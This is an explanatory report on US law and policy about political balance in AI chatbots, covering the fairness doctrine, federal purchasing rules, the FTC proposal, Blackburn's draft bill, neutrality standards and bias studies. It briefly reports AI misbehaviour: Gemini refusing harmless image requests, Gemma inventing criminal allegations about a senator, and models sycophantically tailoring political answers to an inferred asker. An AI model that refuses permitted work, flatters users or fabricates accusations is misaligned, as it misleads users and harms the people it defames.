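# Should the law require AI chatbots to give balanced political views?

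## The broadcast fairness doctrine and the US rules on political bias in AI

The United States does not legally require private developers to make their AI chatbots present political views even-handedly. From 1949 to 1987, a policy called the fairness doctrine imposed a similar duty on radio and television broadcasters. Since 2025, federal officials have tried to keep political bias out of AI, so far through purchasing contracts, consumer protection law and letters to companies. One senator has drafted a bill that would go further.

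People often confuse these measures, which bind very different groups. A condition in a government contract affects only companies that want the contract. A ban on misleading customers lets a company build a chatbot with any political slant, as long as the company is open about it. A direct duty of balance would apply even to companies that don't sell to the government and are open about their chatbots' politics.

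### The fairness doctrine

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses US broadcasters, adopted the fairness doctrine in a 1949 report on whether stations could air their own editorials. The FCC decided that they could, but gave each station two duties. It had to devote a reasonable amount of airtime to controversial issues of public importance, and it had to give its audience a reasonable opportunity to hear contrasting views on those issues. The first duty gets less attention than the second, but without it a station could have complied by avoiding politics.

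Neither duty required stations to give each side equal time. A separate statute, still in force, requires equal opportunities for election candidates. A station chose the issues, speakers and format, and it could broadcast a fiercely one-sided programme if it presented the other side elsewhere in its schedule. The FCC considered the station's output as a whole and judged whether the station had acted reasonably and in good faith.

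The FCC acted on complaints rather than monitoring broadcasts. A complainant had to identify the issue and give grounds for thinking that the station's overall programming had left a side out. If the FCC agreed, it usually told the station to offer airtime to the missing view. From 1967, a more specific rule required a station that aired an attack on someone's honesty or character while discussing a controversial issue to notify that person and offer time to reply. The more serious threat was losing the station's licence, which came up for renewal every few years. The FCC rarely refused a renewal on these grounds, but a refusal would put the station out of business.

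The Supreme Court upheld the fairness doctrine in 1969, largely because broadcast frequencies were scarce. By 1985 the FCC had concluded that the doctrine discouraged stations from covering controversy. In 1987 Congress passed a bill to make the doctrine law, but President Reagan vetoed it, and the FCC stopped enforcing the doctrine that August. The FCC did not delete the text from its rulebook until 2011.

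### How the dispute over "woke AI" began

A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so it has no broadcast schedule to balance, but its developer influences those answers at several points. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that developers train on large amounts of text until it can produce language in reply to a prompt. Developers then shape how the model answers through post-training, for instance by having people rate sample replies and training the model towards the ones they prefer. Finally, the developer gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's first message and that the user normally never sees.

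Political slant can enter at any of these points, as Burtell and Mahmood (2026) argue in *AI Transparency*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump. The source texts may lean one way, the raters may have their own views, and the hidden instructions may influence the chatbot's framing.

Bias in AI became a political fight in February 2024, when Google's Gemini image generator depicted the American Founding Fathers as black women and German Nazi soldiers as racially diverse, while declining to create images of white people. Google apologised and paused the generation of images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a Google senior vice president, explained in a company post that Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The second cause, he wrote, was that the model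 had become more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests.

Burtell and Mahmood argue that the public caught the error only because it clashed with basic historical fact, and that the same impulses shape answers about politics, where no such check exists. The first claim is hard to dispute, but the second does not follow from the pictures alone, since a badly tuned image tool is weak evidence about how a text model answers questions about tax policy.

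Officials then began pressuring technology companies. In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, asked 16 of them for their communications with the Biden administration, to find out whether it had pushed them to censor lawful speech through AI. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after chatbots put Trump last when asked to rank the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey treated the rankings as possible consumer deception under state law. Federal regulators took up a different form of this theory a year later.

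In late 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked Google's Gemma model about herself, and it invented criminal allegations set during an election campaign she never ran. After she complained in a letter, Google soon withdrew the model from the product where she had found it, which shows that a senator can get a product changed quickly without a new law. Blackburn saw the false answer as part of a pattern of bias against conservatives. She may be right, but language models also invent accusations against people who aren't political, and one false answer can't show that conservatives fare worse.

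### Conditions on what the government buys

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025). Its purpose section calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) one of the most destructive ideologies in AI, and defines it broadly enough to include critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. The section cites three examples: the historical images, a model that refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for other races, and a model that told a user not to "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

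In the same section, Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace". The order instead relies on the government's role as a customer, and says the government has an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideological agenda.

Section 3 requires agency heads to buy only LLMs developed in line with two Unbiased AI Principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate responses in favour of ideological dogmas "such as DEI". It also bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological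 judgments in a model's outputs.

The prohibition on encoding judgments does not apply where the user prompted the judgment or can readily find it. A model may therefore write a partisan speech for someone who asks for one. Section 4 also instructs the White House budget office to let vendors meet the second principle by being transparent about their ideological judgments, through disclosure of the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. Together, these provisions restrict hidden political judgments more than political judgments in general. The prohibition is also limited to judgments that developers encode "intentionally", which excludes an unintended slant that a model picks up from its training text. It is unclear whether a model with such a slant would still count as a "neutral" tool under the sentence before the prohibition.

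A vendor that breaks these contract terms gets a reasonable period to fix the problem. If the agency then ends the contract over the violation, the vendor pays the cost of taking the system out of service. The order also allows exceptions for national security systems, and it gives no private person a right to sue.

David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, who designed the order with his colleague Sriram Krishnan, told reporters that "really DEI is the main one" among the ideologies it targeted, according to the Axios article *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*. Critics at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, said neutrality was an impossibly vague standard that the administration could use for its own ends. The money at stake is considerable. Axios noted that xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had each recently won Defense Department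 contracts worth up to $200 million.

On 11 December 2025, three weeks past the executive order's deadline, Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued the instructions that contracting officers need before they can use the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), memorandum M-26-04, repeats the order's two principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". It sets no minimum score for models on any test of neutrality, but it requires agencies to collect paperwork at two levels.

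At the minimum level, an agency asks every LLM vendor for its acceptable use policy, user guides, a way for users to report outputs that break the principles, and a model, system or data card, in which the developer summarises training, known risks and test results. Large developers already publish much of this.

The enhanced level is optional and depends on how the agency means to use the model. Vought suggested that public-facing models might need it. At this level, an agency can ask about post-training, system prompts, content filters, and changes the developer made to comply with any non-federal government's rules. It can also ask for the results of the vendor's own bias evaluations. The memo gives the example of testing with paired prompts, which are requests on political topics that differ only in political side. Vought told agencies that, where practicable, they should avoid demanding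 sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. New contracts must include the terms, and agencies should amend existing contracts where practicable, before exercising any option to extend them. They should also label the requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate a contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a problem. The memo expires after two years, in December 2027, unless the budget director decides otherwise. It expressly does not regulate how people outside government use AI.

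The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing programmes for the whole government, then tried to turn the principles into standard contract language. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared in March. The draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their AI systems followed the two principles, and it again named DEI as its example of a dogma. The GSA reserved the right to test systems at any time with its own benchmarks, including for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and did not have to show contractors the tests. The draft also dropped the executive order's exception for judgments that a user prompts or can readily see. This omission matters because the exception is what made disclosure a way to comply.

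After heavy criticism from industry, mostly over other parts of the clause, the GSA published a revised version on 17 June 2026. It was narrower in most respects, applying only where an LLM processes government data and exempting models inside common products such as word processors, but it was stricter on neutrality. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) point out in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the GSA deleted "commercial efforts", so contractors must "ensure" compliance. The GSA also replaced the reference to DEI with a ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments through a list of methods, which the law firm Venable (2026) quotes: training data selection, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), system prompts, the reference material that a model retrieves, and "other configuration methods".

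The consequences of failure, however, became milder. Under the June text, a contractor owes decommissioning costs only if it fails to fix the problem after specific written notice, and the government must disclose enough for the contractor to understand the finding, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The contracting officer must also cap those costs as a percentage of the contract's value. A reseller might still worry about being held responsible for political bias in a model that another company trained, and Pullin and colleagues note that some of those companies may not know they are supplying a federal contract. Comments on the clause closed on 3 August 2026, and the GSA does not appear to have issued a final version since.

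### The consumer protection route

All of this applies only to the government's own use of AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the general federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices in Section 5 of the FTC Act, has authority over chatbots that the public uses. On 1 July 2026 it proposed a policy statement on how that ban applies to political steering. The FTC (2026) approved the proposal by two votes to none and took comments until 31 July.

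The argument is that AI companies, through their advertising and the basic appeal of the product, lead people to expect answers that aim at accuracy and objectivity, but that some companies deliberately steer answers towards other goals without telling anyone. On this view, a customer who relies on such an answer has been misled about what the product is for. The argument does not cover ordinary errors. The law firm Covington explains on its blog Inside Privacy (2026) that the FTC separates intentional steering from "hallucinations", the false statements that models produce because of technical limits.

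The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) accepts that a company may avert deception by making truthful statements about its model's aims. The statements would have to be prominent enough to change what customers expect, so a line in the terms of service would not be enough. A company that advertised its chatbot as progressive, or as Christian and conservative, would seem to be safe from a deception claim. The theory also applies whichever political side a company favors. Inside Privacy lists changing outputs under political or public pressure among the FTC's examples of risky conduct. On that wording, a company that quietly retuned its model to placate a senator could be as exposed as one that did it to please activists.

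The weak point in the deception argument is its claim about what users expect. The FTC infers those expectations from marketing and the nature of the product, and Chairman Andrew Ferguson asked businesses and consumers to send in their experiences. If many users already assume that each chatbot has its company's own way of answering contested questions, there is less deception to find.

The FTC's proposal also targets state law. Trump had ordered the agency in December 2025 to address state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs", and it singled out Colorado's AI Act, which can make AI companies liable for discriminatory outcomes when customers use their systems. Rozen and Godoy (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, that a company may violate Section 5 if it trains its chatbot to avoid discriminating against particular groups.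 The FTC added that federal law overrides conflicting state laws. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, joined calls to withdraw the proposal. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth.

At the end of August 2026, the Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as proposed, and there is no sign of a final version since then. Even a final version would create no new offence, and the FTC would still have to prove deception in each case. *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), by the law firm BCLP, notes that a policy statement is normally the least binding form of guidance an agency can give.

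### Proposals in Congress

No bill in Congress appears to borrow the fairness doctrine by name. The nearest thing to a direct duty on private developers is in Senator Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a 291-page discussion draft circulated for reaction. The Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced it on 18 March. Most of the draft concerns children, copyright and data centres, but one title would write the purchasing rules of Executive Order 14319 into statute, and another would require outside audits of AI systems for political bias.

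Every provider of a "high-risk" system would need an annual independent audit, according to Fox Rothschild's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Bill Sets Direction for Future US AI Regulation* (2026). Auditors would look for "viewpoint discrimination or discrimination based on political affiliation", according to the draft text quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*. These are different faults. A hiring tool discriminates by affiliation if it marks down applicants for having worked on Republican campaigns. A chatbot might show viewpoint discrimination without treating any person worse, for example by arguing one side of the abortion debate better than the other.

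How many ordinary chatbots the audits would cover depends on the definition of "high-risk". In a summary of an earlier version, from December 2025, the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn applied the label to systems that could seriously harm people's health, safety, rights or livelihoods. It listed schools, hiring, policing and critical infrastructure as examples of where such systems operate. A tutoring chatbot in a public school would probably qualify, but it is unclear whether a general assistant that a pupil uses for homework would.

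Blackburn's stated reason, in *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is that AI platforms should "promote viewpoint diversity—not censorship". She names a broad coalition of supporters: the Recording Industry Association of America, the Motion Picture Association, child-safety campaigners, AI policy groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Mike Davis of the Article III Project, a conservative legal group. They back the bill as a whole, which doesn't mean that a record label seeking protection from digital imitations of its singers also endorses political audits. Davis comes closest to addressing political bias. In the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, he praises the bill for putting into action Trump's policy against state "algorithmic discrimination" mandates, which he says force false outputs.

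Some on the right also oppose the rule. Analysts at the libertarian Cato Institute would rather rely on competition between models with different outlooks. They expect mandatory audits to create an auditing industry and give officials a way to put pressure on developers they dislike. They add that the rule could hurt the people it is meant to help. For example, a company that built a chatbot for a religious community and promised to keep certain content out might fail an audit for viewpoint discrimination.

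Burtell and Mahmood are certain that chatbots lean left, but they also do not propose a law requiring balance. They want Congress to make the largest developers publish their models' intended values, their post-training changes and the results of their neutrality tests. They say that government should not dictate where companies "set the ideological dial". Their proposal would place a direct duty on private companies, but only to disclose this information.

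### The instruments compared

The measures differ most in how a company can avoid them. A developer can avoid the purchasing rules by not selling to the government, and it can answer the FTC's theory with a prominent notice. Neither step would help the provider of a high-risk system under Blackburn's draft. In that respect the draft resembles the fairness doctrine, which a station could escape only by giving up its licence. Unlike the doctrine, though, the draft's audit for discrimination would not require a chatbot to discuss politics.

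| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it requires | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness doctrine | Licensed radio and television stations | Coverage of controversial issues, with contrasting views | Order to offer airtime; at worst, loss of licence | Abandoned in 1987, deleted in 2011 |
| Executive Order 14319 and M-26-04 | Vendors of LLMs to federal agencies | Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, with supporting documents | Termination of the contract and decommissioning costs | In force; the memo lapses in December 2027 unless renewed |
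| GSA clause (June 2026 text) | GSA contractors whose LLMs process government data, and their suppliers | A guarantee of compliance with the same principles; access for government testing | Termination after notice, with capped decommissioning costs | Proposed |
| FTC policy statement | Companies that market AI systems | No undisclosed steering that conflicts with what customers reasonably expect | Case-by-case enforcement, typically an order to stop, with fines for breaching the order | Proposed |
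| Blackburn's audit title | Providers of "high-risk" AI systems | Yearly independent audit for viewpoint and political discrimination | None given in the official summary | Discussion draft |

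## What political neutrality could mean for a chatbot

Executive Order 14319 directs agencies to buy neutral models, and Senator Blackburn's draft would have auditors check for viewpoint discrimination, but neither text includes a test for auditors to run. Developers haven't settled on one either. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, has conceded that there is no agreed definition of political bias or agreed way to measure it.

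People who want neutral chatbots could have at least six different standards in mind. A chatbot can meet one and fail another, and a slanted chatbot could meet any one of them.

### What a regulator would check

The executive order's test is whether the developer intentionally encoded partisan judgments, so a chatbot with an unintended slant could pass. A regulator would need evidence of intent from system prompts and training records. Under Vought's memo, an agency can ask how the system prompt tells the model to respond when reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. It is also hard to distinguish building in a judgment from building a chatbot at all. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), a commentary by the law firm ZwillGen opposing the FTC's proposal, argues that a model has no natural, neutral state from which developers depart. Training a model to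 stop flattering its users will probably change its political answers too.

The broadcast test applies to the output instead. The regulator checks whether contrasting views appear, but must first decide where to look for them. A station could balance its schedule as a whole, but a chatbot user sees only their own conversation, so balance across millions of others does little for them. A chatbot could also include both sides but argue one of them weakly. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that even word order matters, because a speech that "was well received but included controversial claims" sounds worse than one that "included controversial claims but was well received".

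Measuring the space given to each side doesn't solve this, because equal space is not always fair, as Wikipedia co-founder Larry Sanger notes. Wikipedia's policy is instead to present significant views in proportion. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), a comparison of the two encyclopedias, turns that policy into eight conditions, including not exaggerating fringe views. A regulator who adopted this standard would have to rule on how significant each view is.

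Paired prompts test whether a chatbot treats mirror-image requests alike. The regulator sends both requests and compares the answers, which can expose a slant that neither answer reveals alone. In one example from Phan and colleagues, a model declined to write an attack on Islam but wrote a long one on Christianity. They say a model can look consistent without being fair if it hedges every answer or uncritically supports whichever side the prompt favours, so they score even treatment and helpfulness separately.

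Not everyone would call the second behaviour a fault. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, count it as neutral when a chatbot faithfully argues the side a user asked for, and the executive order also allows judgments that the user prompts. Paired prompts have a bigger limitation if they test only requests that already take a side, because a chatbot could treat those alike and still lean when someone asks an open question. The result also depends on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* suggests that two AI graders weighed parts of the same instructions differently.

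A fourth standard is that the chatbot should decline to take sides. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic used a system prompt to instruct Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terms and be able to pass the "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing a view so well that its holders would accept the description. A regulator can easily spot volunteered opinions, but would find it harder to spot a chatbot that refuses only the questions that embarrass one party, because it never states an opinion. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* adds that an answer can be biased through what it emphasises or omits even if each fact in it is correct.

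The fifth standard, fidelity to the best evidence, has the same gap. A regulator can check a chatbot's claims against good sources, but a chatbot can list only a policy's drawbacks without making a false claim. Many questions also have no best answer to check against. When ZwillGen asked three chatbots for the three most influential Americans of the 20th century, they didn't all choose the same names, and none of the lists was wrong.

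### Maximum equal approval

Under the sixth standard, the public judges whether a chatbot is neutral. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) calls this standard maximum equal approval. Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, first rejects the idea that a neutral chatbot should never change anyone's mind. Good arguments persuade people, so a model trained to leave voting intentions unchanged would learn to hide those arguments, or even to lie.

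He proposes instead to show an answer to people on each side of a controversy and ask whether it fairly represents their view, even if it also represents other views. They can approve of the answer without agreeing with it or preferring it to one that backs their side. The best answer is the one with the highest approval that all sides can reach together.

Here is an invented example with three answers to the same question:

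| Answer | Left who call it fair | Right who call it fair | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 45% | 65% |
| B | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| C | 40% | 40% | 40% |

B is the best of the three. A has a higher average than B, but only because the left likes it so much. C is as even as B but worse for everyone.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) states the rule formally. The rule first discards any answer if another has higher approval from one side and no lower approval from the other. From the remaining answers, which economists call the Pareto frontier, it chooses the one with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|, where s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' approval of an answer. In the example, the first step eliminates C, and the second chooses B, with a gap of zero, over A, with a gap of 40 points. The balance of the chosen answer depends on the available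 candidates. Without B, the rule would choose A despite its gap, because both sides prefer A to C.

The argument for the rule is based on equal respect for people, and Stray says explicitly that the rule doesn't treat their opinions as equally good. He and his colleagues also argue that neutrality is meant to keep the trust of both sides, as a mediator must.

One study tested eight kinds of answer on 7,434 Americans, using questions on 20 issues adapted from Reddit posts. One kind was deliberately balanced, with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence on the trade-offs. It ranked first on 12 of the 20 issues, and on a scale from 0 to 1 it averaged 0.68 among conservatives and 0.69 among liberals. So people who disagree about a policy can often approve of the same answer about it.

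It should worry a regulator, though, that participants' fairness ratings for an answer that argued only their own side were within about 2% of their ratings for the balanced one. People evidently find it easy to call an answer fair when it agrees with them. The rule addresses this by having the other side judge the answer too, but a chatbot could still leave out a fact that both sides would rather not hear without losing approval.

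Someone must also decide which groups count as sides. On abortion, Stray and colleagues divided people into those who want it legal in all or most cases and those who want it illegal in all or most cases. A person who would allow it up to 15 weeks has to fit into one of these groups, and an answer could satisfy both groups without mentioning that position. The method can handle more groups, but Stray thinks the practical limit may be as low as three to five. One proposed way to choose them guarantees a place to any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population, where k is the number of sides. With four sides the threshold is 25%, so a view held by 10% of people could be left out.

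Who is polled can also change the answer. Stray gives the example of Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory Armenia and Azerbaijan have fought over, about which chatbots have given different answers in different languages. A poll of Americans would measure approval among people with little stake in the dispute. On domestic issues, a regulator would have to choose whether to poll adults, voters or the chatbot's users. Partisans who understood the rule could also withhold approval from fair answers to try to shift the winning answer towards their side.

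### The argument that neutrality is impossible

All six standards fall short of complete neutrality, and Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that nothing could reach it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Neutrality means not favouring some political viewpoints over others.
2. Every response to a political topic takes some position. Even a commitment to neutrality favours values such as tolerance and civility.
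3. The middle of the political spectrum isn't neutral ground, because moderate views are political views.
4. Silence doesn't help, since inaction favours whichever side is already stronger.
5. Nobody could confirm success anyway. The effects of an answer are uncertain, and a developer's true intentions are hidden.
6. Models learn from human text and human raters, who have biases, and their answers vary at random, so a model that was neutral on average could still be biased in a particular answer.

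The conclusion depends on the second, third and fourth premises. The fifth concerns proof, and something can exist even if no one can prove it. The sixth describes an unsolved engineering problem. The second premise also depends on a very strict definition of neutrality. Fisher and colleagues accept that people may be able to achieve some narrower kinds of neutrality if they admit that these kinds rest on values such as tolerance.

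Instead of full neutrality, they propose eight approximations. Four apply to a single answer: the chatbot could refuse, give related information without answering directly, set out all reasonable views, or label the answer's bias. Three apply to a whole system, which could treat all users and comparable topics alike, mirror each user's politics, or publish its biases. The last is a market of chatbots with different slants.

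One law can't include all of these approximations. A chatbot that mirrors its users does not treat them alike, and requiring every chatbot to be balanced would remove the variety that the last approximation depends on. Disclosure is the closest to what the executive order accepts from vendors, but Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that a biased model can sway people who know about its bias.

They still think the effort is worthwhile, and they borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree. Sanger also doubts that perfect neutrality is possible but defends a "good enough" kind. This reply seems right as far as it goes, since people can tell a fair trial from a rigged one even though no judge is perfectly impartial.

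Goldfarb and colleagues offer some evidence that people can apply an imperfect standard consistently. Two experts used the project's written rules to judge whether about 160 answers were approximately neutral, and their agreement was 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on which way the non-neutral answers leaned was 0.65, just below the project's own minimum of 0.67. Agreement at that level is good enough for comparing chatbots but is a weaker basis for a penalty, because a borderline answer might pass with one expert and fail with the other, and a different panel might have written different rules.

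### Where balance conflicts with truth

Balance best suits questions like abortion. Evidence can settle some medical points but not the moral status of a fetus, so a chatbot can set out both positions and decline to choose without hiding anything. Even here, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the one that argued their side, the largest loss that Stray and colleagues highlight. They attribute it to people's dislike of seeing the opposing case at all.

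Joe Biden won the 2020 presidential election, and courts rejected dozens of challenges to the result, yet many Republicans still believe that it was stolen. A chatbot that presented both claims as equally credible would mislead its users. If neutrality meant treating paired prompts alike, the chatbot would have to write "the election was stolen" and "the election was legitimate" with equal conviction. A standard of equal approval might favour a vague answer over a plain one, since the plain one would probably lose more approval among Republicans than it gained among Democrats. Only fidelity to the evidence gives the right result, and it still lets the chatbot explain why people doubt the outcome. Fisher and colleagues draw a related distinction between a user who asks for the arguments on each side of a conspiracy theory and one who asks how much longer "they" can keep the secret.

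Stray and colleagues left disputes over facts out of their study, asking whether people favour carbon taxes and not whether the climate is changing. They expect equal approval to push chatbots towards the facts, because people object to misleading arguments, but they leave this for future work. The 2020 election is a reason to doubt their prediction, since the people best placed to object to a false claim are often on the side that already rejects it.

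Climate policy raises questions of both fact and values. Human activity is the main cause of recent warming, and a chatbot would be wrong to give equal weight to the denial of this. Whether to tax carbon depends partly on how much people today should pay to protect people later, which is a matter of values. Estimates of what a tax would cost fall in between. Honest experts differ on them, so the chatbot should give a range.

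Whether a model can satisfy both of the executive order's principles depends on how officials define neutrality. If neutrality means only that developers don't secretly build in partisan judgments, a truthful model can comply, because a fact doesn't become partisan when one party dislikes it. If it means equal airtime or equal approval, the principles conflict over the 2020 election. The order's broad definition of DEI creates another difficulty because it includes unconscious bias and systemic racism, which are politically charged ideas but also involve claims that researchers can test. A model that accurately reported a study finding discrimination in hiring would satisfy the truth-seeking principle, but an official could still accuse it of promoting a dogma.

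Supporters of a balance rule have a good answer to most of this, which is to separate factual questions from value questions and require balance only on the latter. Goldfarb and colleagues use a similar procedure. It sorts prompts into types, including factual questions, "should" questions, requests to argue a side and questions with a loaded premise, and applies a different standard to each. A chatbot must present the sides evenly on a "should" question, but it fails if it treats a weakly supported claim as equal to a strongly supported one. Under rules like these, a chatbot could give balanced views on abortion and still state plainly who won the 2020 US presidential election.

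Someone then has to sort facts from opinions, which is difficult. Stray and colleagues suspect that most disputes about facts are disputes about which sources to trust, and people's values influence whom they trust. If developers do the sorting, a biased company can label its own opinions as facts. If the government does it, officials decide which disputed claims count as settled. President Trump, whose administration wrote the current purchasing rules, has long insisted that he won the 2020 election. An independent panel with members from both parties would be better than either, though the parties would fight over who sat on it.

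A narrower rule could cover only a list of value questions, such as whether abortion should be legal. That would be much easier to enforce, but it would miss many of the complaints that started the dispute. For instance, it would not cover Gemini's pictures of the Founding Fathers, because they got historical facts wrong.

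## Whether chatbots lean left and how their developers respond

The case for a balance rule depends largely on the claim that chatbots favour the left. Most studies of American politics, including those from 2026, support that claim, with xAI's Grok as the main exception. The size of the lean is much less certain, because it varies with the method, the country and the information the chatbot has about the person asking.

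### Political questionnaires

The earliest evidence came from quizzes written for people. The Political Compass Test has 62 statements, such as that it is foolish to be proud of the country you were born in, and each answer shifts the respondent's position on an economic or a social axis. When researchers gave the test to ChatGPT in 2023, its answers placed it among left-wing libertarians.

The test offers four answers, from strong agreement to strong disagreement, and no way to abstain. Chatbots often reply that they have no opinions, so researchers instructed them to pick an option. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that most studies using the test had done this, and that it distorted the results. Models gave substantively different answers when they could respond freely. Their answers also changed with how they were forced to choose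 and with small changes in wording. Hardly anyone asks a chatbot to fill in a survey, so a score from forced answers is a poor guide to what users see.

Later researchers fixed some of these flaws and still found a lean. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) varied the format so that a model whose answers didn't depend on the content of the statements would land near the centre of the map. The larger models still landed mostly in the left-libertarian quarter. A small model near the centre may therefore be answering without regard to content rather than giving moderate answers.

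A bigger problem is that models adjust their answers to the person asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave three questionnaires to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One questionnaire used 1,540 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, which let them compare the models with real Democrats and Republicans. All six models leaned left on all three. On the Pew questions that most divided the parties, the models were closer to Democrats 75–82% of the time.

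Törnberg and Schimmel then repeated 500 of the most partisan Pew questions, adding a sentence in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. The share of answers closer to Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat instead, the share rose only to 85–93%. To find out why, they had the models guess who was asking the original questions. Nearly all the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic, and in a separate test 75% of replies identified the Democratic answer as the one the asker wanted. On this account, part of the measured slant comes from models tailoring their answers to please a presumed liberal academic.

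The experiment doesn't explain away the left lean. A model may have treated "as a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request for a conservative view. Models whose answers already match Democrats' on three out of four questions also have little room to move further left. And users who don't mention their politics still get left-leaning answers by default.

The effect looks much smaller among real users. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers had 160 Americans ask their own ChatGPT accounts the same questions just before the 2026 midterms, with memory of past conversations on and off. In preliminary results, memory moved answers towards the user's party by a tenth of a standard deviation, or roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. ChatGPT recommended a vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests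 for voting advice. The slant came from what the answers emphasised, which a user would struggle to notice.

### Ratings by people in both parties

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) instead asked people to judge ordinary answers. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then showed 10,007 Americans pairs of anonymised answers and asked how slanted the answers were. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that, across 180,126 assessments, Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted.

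The lean didn't appear on every subject. People saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. The study's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), adds that one widely used model leaned left on 24.

The study's most persuasive finding is that Democrats noticed the slant too, since they had no partisan reason to complain. But people can also see a slant in an accurate answer, so these ratings don't show that the models got anything wrong.

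Westwood and his colleagues also told the models to be neutral. The answers became more ambivalent, people rated them as less slanted, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. Developers can evidently reduce perceived slant with a short instruction, and they have a commercial reason to do so even without a law.

The lean persisted in newer models. In their work on balanced answers, Stray and colleagues also tested the default answers of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1. The raters didn't know which model wrote each answer. For every model except Grok, people on the liberal side of an issue approved of the default answers more, on average, than people on the conservative side did. On a few issues, though, most of the models got higher approval from conservatives.

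### Paired prompts

Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety paired subjects, such as Obama with Reagan and socialism with capitalism, and asked models to argue for and against each. An AI judge gave each model separate scores for consistent tone and helpfulness.

None of the leading models reached 50% for consistent tone. Grok 4.1 Fast scored highest at 47%, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 41%, GPT-5.5 scored 38%, and Grok 4.3 scored lowest at 25%. The highest and lowest scores came from two versions of the same company's model, so a finding about one version may not hold for the next.

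These scores measure how unevenly a model treats the two sides, not which side it favours overall. A model could score badly by favouring the left on guns and the right on taxes. The matched subjects also aren't perfectly equivalent. Obama and Reagan did different things in office, so honest criticism of them would differ in content.

### Role-play and European politics

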